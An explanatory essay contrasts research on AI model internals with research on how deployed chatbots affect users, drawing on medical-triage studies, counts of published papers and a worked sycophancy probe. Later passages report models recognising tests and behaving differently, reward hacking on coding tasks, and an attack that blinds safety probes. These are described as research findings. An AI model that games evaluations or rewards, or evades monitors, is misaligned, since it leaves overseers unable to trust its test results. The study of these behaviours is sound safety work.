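# Research on what deployed AI does to its users, compared with research on the models themselves

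## From a model's internals to a user's life

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study models, the trained programs that produce text, images or decisions. Others study the people who use those programs and what happens to their health, work, learning, judgement and relationships. Most of the models studied are large language models, which reply to a written message one fragment of a word at a time. They compute each fragment using billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on large collections of text. Deploying a model means releasing it inside a product that people use, such as ChatGPT, along with instructions, memory, filters and an interface.

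People take serious matters to these products. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a US health-policy organisation, 32% of American adults said they had turned to a chatbot for health information in the past year. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing medical chatbots, cites the same poll as finding that 41% of these users said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician. It also cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations on Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which dealt with personal symptoms or a condition.

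Such a user cares about what happens after the model answers, but much of the evidence concerns the model's internals or its answers. If researchers show that a model's internals represent a medical emergency, or that its answers match those of doctors on a test, how much can we conclude about what happens to the patient?

### Five links

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) includes a case about a 36-year-old with asthma who is wheezing and has used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. Physicians on the team judged that this patient should go to an emergency department. A real person in that state might type the same description into a chatbot.

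The model turns the message into numbers, transforms them layer by layer, and produces a text from the result. The model is part of a product, which also includes hidden instructions from the company, perhaps a memory of earlier chats, and perhaps a banner with an emergency number. The conversation includes what the person mentions, what the chatbot asks, and what the person takes from the reply. Finally, the person goes to hospital or waits, and recovers or gets worse.

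| Link | What a researcher would measure in the asthma case | Usual kind of research |
|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | Whether the numbers inside the model separate emergencies from harmless cases | Model-internal research |
| Output | Whether the reply to a fixed description gives the right level of urgency | Pre-deployment testing |
| Product | Whether the advice and the warnings still appear correctly in the finished app | Pre-deployment testing, or outside audits after release |
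| Conversation | What the person reveals, what the chatbot asks, what the person understands | Studies with live users; companies' usage logs |
| Decision and outcome | Whether the person gets care in time, and their health afterwards | User-outcome research |

The links are in order of distance from the model, which is not always the order in which they occur. For example, the product's instructions reach the model before it writes anything, and a long conversation passes through the middle links repeatedly.

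Model-internal research studies a model's weights, its training and the numbers it computes as it runs. It includes interpretability (the study of how a model's internal computation produces its outputs) and much of the work on alignment (the effort to make models behave as their developers intend). Pre-deployment testing examines a model's behaviour before release, usually on fixed questions or with simulated users. User-outcome research measures what happens to people who use a deployed system. Some companies divide their staff in a similar way. The *Research* page of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists separate teams for interpretability, alignment, stress-testing and societal impacts.

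*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) divides evaluation into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Its central argument is that tests of technical components cannot by themselves establish that a system is safe, because human and systemic factors help determine whether harm follows. The five links divide the technical side more finely than this older scheme but stop at the individual, while the older scheme also covers society.

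### From computation to answer

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer while processing text. People can't interpret these lists directly, so Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained additional models to translate them into sentences (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). A simpler tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether it describes an emergency.

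Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, trained probes on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, using 400 short patient cases, 144 hazardous and 256 benign. The best probe scored 0.98 on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one (guessing would give 0.5). Yet the model's own written answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazardous cases, or 45%.

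The contrast is less exact than those two figures suggest. The team scored the answers by searching them for keywords, and a refined search raised the share of flagged hazards to 73%. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks cases, while a detection rate depends on where someone sets the cut-off, so subtracting one from the other does not measure the gap. Most of the hazardous cases (132 of 144) came from a set written by a physician, whereas most of the benign ones (188 of 256) were real messages from patients. A classifier that only told the two sources apart would reach an AUROC of about 0.83, though the probe did considerably better. A model's activations can probably still carry information about a danger that its answer leaves out, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

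The standard way to study a model's outputs is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model answers the same questions, so scores are easy to collect and compare. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study from November 2026, applied this approach to respiratory questions. The advice from ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference level of urgency, or an acceptable alternative, in 88.7% of responses, compared with 82.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 75.3% for Grok 4.1. For someone who cannot breathe, the relevant figure is how often a model under-triages, meaning that it recommends less urgent care than the patient needs. Among 50 responses to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four and Grok 4.1 under-triaged eleven.

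Benchmarks make results comparable by leaving out the user. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that tests centred on the model treat the variety of users as noise to eliminate, although that variety is among the things a decision-maker most needs to know about. The paper also notes that evaluators rarely connect such tests systematically with local studies of people using the tools.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, which makes pre-deployment safety testing less reliable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, their translations of its activations suggested that the model sometimes represented the exchange as a test without indicating this in its text. Such evidence can help researchers judge how much weight to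 give a test score, though it provides no information about users.

### The product and the conversation

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues published their test of it on 23 February. They gave it 60 written cases in 16 versions each, which produced 960 responses. In the asthma case, 28 of 32 responses wrongly advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. One explanation described a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but then discounted it.

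The product under-triaged clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, or 52%. Those responses came from four written cases about two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). In a supplementary set on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the team found no under-triage in 128 responses. *CARE-Bench* repeats the figure as a share of "clear emergency vignettes", which makes the sample of emergencies sound broader than it was.

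Some of the failures lay outside the advice. In the case of a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only the patient's account, but in none of 16 when it also contained normal laboratory results. A benchmark that scored only the model's text would have missed this. Conversely, a well-placed warning may protect a user from a poor answer.

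Unlike many real patients' accounts, all of these cases were complete and well organized. The evaluation–deployment gap is the difference between a model's score in testing and the result when people use it. This gap can be large. In one experiment, diagnostic accuracy fell from 94.5% to 34.5% once laypeople had to supply the information.

Researchers can test what a change in the conversation does by running a randomised trial. They assign people to conditions by chance, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck, and a later difference in outcome can be credited to the condition. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run at Google from June 2025 to April 2026. In the Fitbit app, 13,917 people described real symptoms to a chatbot built on Gemini, which was randomly assigned one of five sets of instructions. One set, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user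 lead the conversation. The other four made the chatbot draw out more information before it gave a final list of possible diagnoses. These interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one, counting a result as accurate if the right diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five.

The product's instructions therefore changed the conversation and, through it, the diagnosis. It is unclear how far this result generalises. The trial judged diagnoses against what participants said a clinician had told them, and only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a clinician's diagnosis. The trial also didn't measure urgency or recovery. Urgency matters in the asthma case because ChatGPT Health recognised the asthma flare but gave the wrong advice about how urgently to seek care.

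### Measuring what became of the person

At the last link, a researcher would want to know how long the asthma patient took to reach a hospital, whether doctors admitted them, and how well they were breathing a week later. An observational study could measure these outcomes without assigning who uses a chatbot. It might compare the medical records of asthma patients who choose to consult chatbots with the records of those who do not.

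The main risk in such a comparison is confounding, where a third factor affects both chatbot use and health and produces a difference that the chatbot did not cause. KFF found that some people, especially younger adults, ask a chatbot partly because they have trouble affording or reaching health care. Trouble reaching care also makes asthma worse. Chatbot users could therefore fare worse than other patients even if the chatbot's advice was excellent.

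Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that researchers should treat a model as an intervention and measure its effects on people, and they describe the limitations of each method. Randomised trials deal with confounding, but participants drop out, may behave differently because they know someone is logging their conversations, and usually take part for only a few weeks. Field studies capture natural behaviour on a large scale but cannot establish cause, and companies hold most of the data. Simulations expose nobody to harm, but simulated users drift into unrealistic behaviour over long exchanges and cannot reveal risks that are absent from the training data of the models playing them.

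Readers of any study need to know the effect size, meaning how large a difference is, and how confident the researchers are that it did not arise by chance. In a big sample, even a negligible difference can be very unlikely to be chance. Breda and colleagues found such a difference between the gender mix of the participants whose cases clinicians reviewed and that of the full study population (p < 0.001), but its size was only 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same effect can also leave very different impressions in different units, even when both are legitimate. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, the share of borderline cases in which the recommendation shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, or ten percentage points. Their abstract gives the effect as an odds ratio of 11.7, which is their statistical model's estimate of the odds of a shift with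 the reassurance divided by the odds without it.

A study of users may also measure the wrong thing. A proxy outcome is a measure that is easy to collect and stands in for the result that matters. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, finds that nearly all people who use chatbots for health consider the information helpful. That is a proxy, because people can find wrong advice helpful, as the asthma patient might have on reading that a doctor's visit within two days would be enough.

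Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, use the term "proxy displacement" for treating a convenient measure as a valid one without evidence that it is. Among their 28 cases is a health-care system that used cost as a stand-in for medical need and under-enrolled Black patients. They propose to measure utility instead, which they define as a change in what a person can do:

U = C<sub>after</sub> − C<sub>before</sub>

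Here C is a list of indicators, such as the quality of decisions or the retention of a skill, for a particular user, goal and setting. U measures lasting change if C<sub>before</sub> is what the person could do before ever using the system, but only immediate help if it is what they could do unaided at the same moment. A chatbot might provide one without the other, for example by getting the asthma patient to hospital tonight but leaving them no better at recognising the next attack.

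### Where the boundary blurs

Studying models can't be cleanly separated from studying people, partly because people's judgements help shape the models. Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. In a common form of it, people rate or compare the model's answers, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. But a rating records what someone thought of an answer on reading it, so it is a proxy outcome.

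Mitchell and colleagues object that current methods account only for such immediate preferences. They would like developers to track changes in users over months, such as declining skills, and feed those measures back into training as a reward signal, so that effects on users would shape the model itself. Any error in the measures would also enter training, and they caution that software that estimates a person's psychological state from their messages gives at best a weak approximation unless it has been properly validated.

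Tools from research on model internals have moved into products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google runs probes that read activations in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect attempts at misuse. At Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift away from the long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and towards nearer-term safety work, including catching misaligned behaviour as it happens in training and deployment. Such monitors run on real traffic, but they detect properties of a request or of the model. They provide evidence about users' outcomes only if someone links the conversations to what the users did next.

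## How research effort is divided

In researchers' counts of AI papers, few papers measure outcomes for users. Most of these counts sort papers by topic or field, not by the stage they study, from a model's computation to its effects on a person's life. The counts show clearly more research on models and their outputs than on effects on users, but the size of the gap depends heavily on whose work is included.

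### A count of 9,439 papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what leading companies and universities publish. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). A peer-reviewed version with the same totals appeared in *IEEE Access* in 2026.

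Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. The team searched its titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they also gathered research from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They did not do the same for Meta, and they say the sample probably understates the companies' influence as a result.

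To find papers on safety and reliability, the team first kept those containing at least one word from a list that included "safety", "bias", "evaluation" and "trust", which roughly halved the set. An OpenAI language model then read each title and abstract and judged whether the paper was on the topic, which left 1,178. The model also put each paper into exactly one of eight categories, such as alignment, interpretability, testing and evaluation, or "post-deployment risks and model traits". The paper gives three names for this model (o3-mini, o4-mini and what appears to be GPT-4o mini) and does not report checking the model's labels against human ones.

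The team also divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company is credited with half of the paper and half of the citations. This method, fractional authorship, stops an institution from getting full credit for a paper that one of its members wrote with thirty people elsewhere. It reduces the totals to 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

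The companies published fewer papers than the universities, but theirs were cited more, with an average of 78 citations each compared with 22. The company figure leaves out one of OpenAI's best-known papers. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" had about 13,000 citations, while all the OpenAI papers in the data had 17,709 combined.

The companies' safety and reliability research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while the category for post-deployment risks stayed small. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in the whole database on moderation and filtering, the parts of a product that screen what users send and receive.

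They then ran a separate keyword search for eight high-risk topics across all the generative-AI papers, including those the classifier had not labelled as safety research.

| Topic | Some of the words searched for | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | hospital, health insurance, clinician | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | misinformation, disinformation, spam, phishing | 53 | 8 |
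| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors, factual error | 28 | 24 |
| Behavioural effects | sycophancy, persuasion, addictive, reward-hacking | 16 | 6 |
| Commerce | adverts, marketing, hiring, recruiting | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure | model cards, audits, evaluation standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 3 | 2 |

According to the paper, 217 university papers (6% of the university total) and 67 company papers (4% of the company total) dealt with these topics. Only 16 university papers and 6 company papers covered behavioural effects, which include sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The team found no papers on addiction or on the relationships people form with chatbots.

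### What the 4% measures

The 4% applies only to company papers and depends on which words appear in a title or abstract, so it is not the share of all research that looks at what happens to users. The team's own summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), comes close to presenting it that way when it reports that "only 4% of generative AI papers address real-world deployment impacts".

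The search terms are a poor guide to whether a paper studied users. The medical list has only three terms, so it misses a trial whose abstract mentions "patients" and "doctors" but no hospital or clinician. It would include a paper that tested a model on questions written by clinicians, or one that searched a model's activations for signs of a medical emergency, even if no patient took part. "Reward-hacking", on the behavioural list, usually means that a model has exploited a flaw in how its training scores it, which concerns the model rather than its users. Nobody has measured the net error from these omissions and wrong inclusions.

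The paper also gives a more relevant estimate, that around 15–35% of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with deployment, for example through user studies or live monitoring. The team got this range by asking two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. If it is right, a good deal of research on deployed systems is counted in a category that looks like laboratory testing. But the range is weak evidence, because both models left many papers unclassified, and Claude assigned most of its unclassified papers to pre-deployment only when the researchers pressed it.

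The paper also contains some slips in its numbers:

- A row labelled "All Generative AI" lists 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers. These add up to 8,261, which is exactly 1,178 short of 9,439, so the row evidently leaves out the safety papers. The totals of 3,578 and 1,527 do include them, and the 4% and 6% are unaffected.
- The text counts 57 university papers on medicine and the table 53. The text also describes the universities' lead on medicine and misinformation as "3 or 5 times", although its figures give about six to one.
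- The columns of the table add up to 220 and 70 instead of 217 and 67. A few papers that matched two lists would explain this.

The choice of sample matters more than any of these. It excludes trials by psychologists or economists at universities outside the six and by doctors at unaffiliated hospitals. The data also end in March 2025, before Google began its symptom-checking trial in the Fitbit app and before ChatGPT Health existed. Counting papers also does not measure the money or staff behind them. The large Fitbit trial would count as one paper, the same as an afternoon's test of one model on a fixed list of questions.

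### Who studies people

A newer count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), covers methods as well as topics. To find out whether AI safety research addresses harm to Black people, Silva and Oduro used DeepSeek language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers they identified, eight mentioned race and none named a Black community.

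Their data also show what kinds of evidence each field uses. A paper can count in more than one row.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

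Among safety papers, analyses of internals outnumber studies of people by about 34 to 1. For safety and ethics papers combined, the percentages imply roughly 910 that analyse internals and 470 that study people, a ratio of about two to one. Most research on people at these conferences is classed as ethics. Much of that field concerns fairness and privacy in machine learning generally, so many of the 470 probably have nothing to do with chatbots. A study of people may also measure only what participants think of an explanation on a screen, not effects on their health or skills.

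Part of the contrast also comes from Silva and Oduro's definitions. They count interpretability as safety research, even on toy models, and classify most work on privacy and social bias as ethics. They acknowledge this and test some of their conclusions in ways that do not depend on the labels. They had a second language model repeat part of the classification, and the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research 98% of the time. The agreement figures do not cover the methods and evidence in the table.

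Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers the conferences accepted. Interpretability and monitoring grew from about 19 papers to more than 400, but fell from 56% to 33% of safety papers as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training grew faster. The share of safety papers that mentioned any harm to people or social groups barely changed, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25.

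None of the ten conferences specialises in medicine, psychology, economics or human–computer interaction, and the count excludes journals. It covers what AI researchers present to one another, so it can't be used to determine how many studies of users exist.

### Two research communities

If safety researchers study models and ethics researchers study people, it matters whether they work together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences and built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

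That figure probably overstates the separation. The paper also reports that 73.5% of collaborations involving a safety author, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics author, were with someone in the same field. The three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation leaves out authors who published in both fields, who made up 51% of the network by the paper's count. (One paper with keywords from each field was enough to place an author in both.) Among authors who kept to a single field, collaboration between the fields was uncommon. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random.

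The number of papers that count as safety research depends heavily on who classifies them. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for papers in both datasets. The two sets of labels agreed on 81% of the ethics papers. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety research, Silva and Oduro's classifier put only 27% in that class. It labeled most of the others as reliability or general machine learning. The claim that safety research neglects users can therefore be much weaker under one definition than under another.

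Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that 95.4% of 3,555 papers by the two groups did not engage substantively with the other field. They call this "disengagement" and describe it as a deliberate refusal, but their scoring cannot distinguish a refusal from a technical paper whose authors had no reason to discuss ethics. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, assigned the scores, and the researchers checked all of the papers it rated as engaged but only 100 of the others.

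Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list sycophancy among the risks that safety papers study, and emotional over-reliance on AI among those that ethics papers study. The two may be linked, with some users coming to depend on a model because it flatters them. Research on flattery alone can't establish whether it causes dependence, and researchers who study only dependence may not know which feature of the model to change. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that almost no safety papers used methods that involve affected people in the research.

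### Inside the companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is an older count, useful mainly as history. It covers 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving how models learn from human feedback, 19 about interpretability and only nine about safety evaluations. The count deliberately excluded research on reducing the risks of systems already in use, so it isn't evidence that the companies ignored their users.

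Developers also report on their models when they release them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 such reports and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders, for evaluations of seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' reporting was sparse, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance more thoroughly than developers did.

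Even this survey of "social impact", by Reuel and colleagues, leaves out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, because these depend on how someone deploys the model. The exclusion is sensible for a study of base models, but it means that a developer could do well on all seven matters without knowing how its product affected users.

At Anthropic the balance looks more even. On 24 November 2026, the company's *Societal Impacts* page listed 51 posts by its alignment team, 35 by its interpretability team and 38 by the team that stress-tests models, compared with 25 on societal impacts and 26 on economics. On 1 December it listed 50 for alignment, 35 for interpretability, 30 for societal impacts and 28 for economics. Since the alignment total fell, the company must sometimes remove or relabel posts, so small differences mean little.

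These numbers are a rough guide at best, because a post may be a long paper or a short announcement. The posts on people also differ in how directly they measure outcomes for users. One describes a survey of nearly 81,000 users about their hopes and fears for AI, and another measures how much freedom people give AI agents. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* directly tests an effect on users' judgement. In its experiment, 50 professional analysts worked with an agent that favoured a randomly chosen option at each key decision.

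### Why the effort leans towards models

Strauss and colleagues attribute this division of research effort partly to commercial incentives. A company's logs may contain evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, and publishing it could invite lawsuits. Research on the model carries less of that risk and may improve the product. Delaney and colleagues point out that training on human feedback began as a safety technique and also made models more helpful. The developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave low priority to social-impact disclosures that did not help with product adoption or legal compliance.

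Companies' interest in protecting their products can't fully explain why the high-risk topics get so little research, because universities have no chatbot to protect and did only slightly better. These topics made up 6% of university papers, two percentage points more than at the companies. Safety and reliability research as a whole was a smaller share of the universities' output (12%) than of the companies' (about one in six papers). Commercial incentives may affect what companies publish more than what they study. A firm has good reasons to learn how its product affects customers and to keep the findings to itself. Strauss and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company was withholding work from competitors.

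Their other main explanation is concern about catastrophic risk. People who believe that a highly capable model might one day act against human interests see the model itself as the source of danger, so they have reason to study its internals and training. Consistent with this, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that the safety papers mostly try to anticipate risks from what AI may become able to do, while the ethics papers deal more with injustice and tangible harm.

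The published work supports this explanation less clearly than expected. Silva and Oduro found only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, on the four topics most directly tied to catastrophe: controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Some researchers surely work on interpretability because they fear a catastrophe and don't say so in the abstract. But the preference for studying models extends far beyond these four topics, so it probably has other causes too.

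Access to data is one possible explanation for how research effort is divided. Companies can see how people use their products over months, while outside researchers depend on small public collections of conversations or on incidents that reach the press. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give vetted researchers protected access to their records. Lack of access limits large studies of natural behaviour, but outsiders can still recruit volunteers, give them a public chatbot and measure the results. Access does not guarantee publication either, since the companies have the data but devoted a smaller share of their papers to high-risk topics than the universities did.

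How easy the work is to do and publish probably matters as much as any of these factors. Delaney and colleagues observe that interpretability research doesn't require the largest models, produces results that suit academic papers and is fairly safe to make public. Tests on fixed questions are also quick. The structured test of ChatGPT Health appeared less than seven weeks after the product's launch, whereas the Fitbit trial took ten months to run. Researchers who need several publications to get a job therefore have a reason to prefer the quicker work. This explains the lean toward studying models but doesn't justify it, because a hospital choosing a chatbot gains little from another benchmark if nobody has measured what patients do with the advice.

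### Should research on models come first?

There is a serious case for favouring research on the models themselves, because some harms are too severe to wait and measure in users. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer needs to find out before release. Studies of users are also bad at detecting rare disasters. A trial with 10,000 participants would almost certainly miss one that happened to one user in ten million.

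This argument is strong for the harms it covers, but it leaves out many others, such as loneliness, lost skills and misplaced trust, which may develop slowly and affect many people a little. Researchers cannot detect these harms in a model's activations, because they are changes in a person. Developers can also study people without exposing everyone first, by running a small trial with consenting participants before a wide release, as drug companies do.

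Another argument for working on the models is that an hour spent improving a model may do more good than an hour spent measuring its effects. A better-trained model helps every user at once, including those no researcher would have recruited, whereas a study of users helps them only once someone acts on it.

A bad change to a model also reaches every user. Silva and Oduro list several papers that found that measures meant to make models safer, such as toxic-language filters and alignment training, harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. A developer who looked only at the average score on a safety benchmark could have mistaken such a change for an improvement. Some failures also lie outside the model, like the missing crisis banner in ChatGPT Health. Strauss and colleagues add that outside developers who build on a company's model may not include the safeguards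 in the company's own app, and that little or no published research examines how well these developers replace them. Better training might reduce the need for those safeguards, but it doesn't show whether they work.

A more modest argument is that people should do what they are good at. Reuel and colleagues note that developers of a general model often lack the knowledge needed to evaluate a particular use. A hospital, for example, knows its patients better than an AI company does. This is a good reason for different people to do the two kinds of research, as long as someone does both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when two groups split the work neatly, problems that belong to both can go unstudied.

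Those who want more attention to present harms argue that talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to unlikely future catastrophes takes them away from people whom AI is already harming, many of them in marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. One reply, which Silva and Oduro quote from the physicist Max Tegmark, is that extinction would make every other problem irrelevant. This is a reason to devote a great deal of effort to preventing extinction if the risk is substantial, but it doesn't show that the next interpretability paper would do more good by reducing that risk than a trial would do by helping today's users.

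The distraction argument also assumes that effort can move freely between the two kinds of work. Money largely can, but skills move less easily. An expert in neural networks who gave up interpretability could not immediately run a good clinical trial. A funder who wants more user-outcome research would probably do better to pay psychologists, doctors and economists than to redirect interpretability teams.

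Roytburg and Miller also describe an objection from the other side, the scoping argument, in which engineers complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model or its training. This criticism is fair for some recommendations but applies much less to a measured outcome. If a trial found that one version of a chatbot left people lonelier than another, engineers would have a definite result to work with, though they would still need to find out which difference between the versions caused it.

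## What research on internals does and what it can show

Most interpretability methods start from a model's activations, so researchers usually need access to its weights.

### A direction for flattery

Suppose a team wants to detect sycophancy inside a model. They collect messages in which a user describes a weak business plan, and pair each with a flattering answer and a frank one. They run the answers through the model and record the activation at one layer, often averaged over the words of the answer. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

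| Answer | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answer A | (5, 8) | 9.4 |
| Sycophantic answer B | (7, 6) | 9.0 |
| Plain answer A | (2, 4) | 4.4 |
| Plain answer B | (4, 2) | 4.0 |
| New answer | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| New answer after steering | (3.2, 3.6) | 4.8 |

The mean activation is (6, 7) for the sycophantic answers and (3, 3) for the plain ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives a direction:

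v = (6, 7) − (3, 3) = (3, 4)

This vector has a length of 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length 1, u = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an answer on u measures how far its activation lies in that direction. For the new answer, the projection is 5 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.8. The sycophantic answers average 9.2 and the others 4.2, so the new answer would count as sycophantic under a cut-off halfway between them, at 6.7.

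This is about the simplest linear probe. More often, researchers have an algorithm choose the direction and cut-off that best separate the labelled examples. Both methods use labelled activations to build a probe that produces a score.

The same direction can also change the model's behaviour. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model is writing:

h′ = h + αu

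Here h is the original activation and α sets the strength. With α = −3, the new answer's activation moves from (5, 6) to (3.2, 3.6) and its projection falls to 4.8, close to those of the plain answers. The later layers then compute from the altered numbers, and the model should write something less flattering. To check this, the team generates many answers with and without steering and has people or another model rate them. If the steering is too strong, the text usually becomes incoherent.

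Suppose a team finds a direction in a model's activations that may represent sycophancy. If projections onto the direction separate sycophantic answers from other answers in data the team did not use to find it, the direction tracks sycophancy. If adding the direction to the activations changes the answers' sycophancy ratings, and adding a random direction of the same length doesn't, the direction also affects how sycophantic the model is. Neither result shows that any user is better or worse off. A person with a weak business plan might drop it after an honest answer, ignore the answer, or switch to a more flattering chatbot. To find out, researchers would have to give steered and unsteered versions of the model to different people and compare what happened to them.

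### Probes and steering on real models

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies this method to reward hacking, or gaming a score. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built a direction from the difference in means on simple, artificial coding examples. To check what the direction represented, the team looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Probes for this signal caught cases of reward hacking that another language model missed when reading the model's written reasoning.

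The same work found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) at three sets of tasks. Those figures include behaviour that varies widely in seriousness, from reasoning about hidden tests to copying a memorised solution. The title's claim that models "know" is also stronger than the evidence, which shows a signal that accompanies the behaviour.

A probe can fail when the data change. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how researchers in 2021 found a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to encode one simple concept until they tried a different dataset. It also cites an attack by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's recall, the share of true cases it catches, to zero. The attackers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. But a developer that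 trains a model against its own probe could produce the same result by accident.

Anthropic used steering in its 2025 safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Henry's account of the company's documentation, the model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers built steering directions from contrasting sentences such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", then steered the model away from recognising a test. It voiced suspicion less often, and with some directions the rate of harmful actions rose to 8 or 9%, though in most settings it was between 0 and 5%. Steering in random directions had neither effect.

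The steering experiment shows that the model's perfect score depended partly on recognising the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) goes further than the details support. It concludes that the original tests measured the model's awareness of being tested instead of its alignment, and that the model deliberately chose the ethical action to pass. But even at its worst, the steered model behaved no worse than its predecessor, which took the harmful action about 11% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles. The experiment can't give the rate of harmful actions in ordinary use, because the steered model is an altered version that no customer uses.

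### Finding features without choosing them first

A probe can find only what researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations into parts without anyone naming the parts beforehand. Researchers feed it activations from a large body of text. It converts each into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original as a weighted sum:

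h ≈ f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + f<sub>3</sub>d<sub>3</sub> + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the activation. Training rewards rebuilding the activation accurately and penalises using many features at once. For a flattering answer about a business plan, the f values might be high for features related to praise and start-ups and zero for almost all others.

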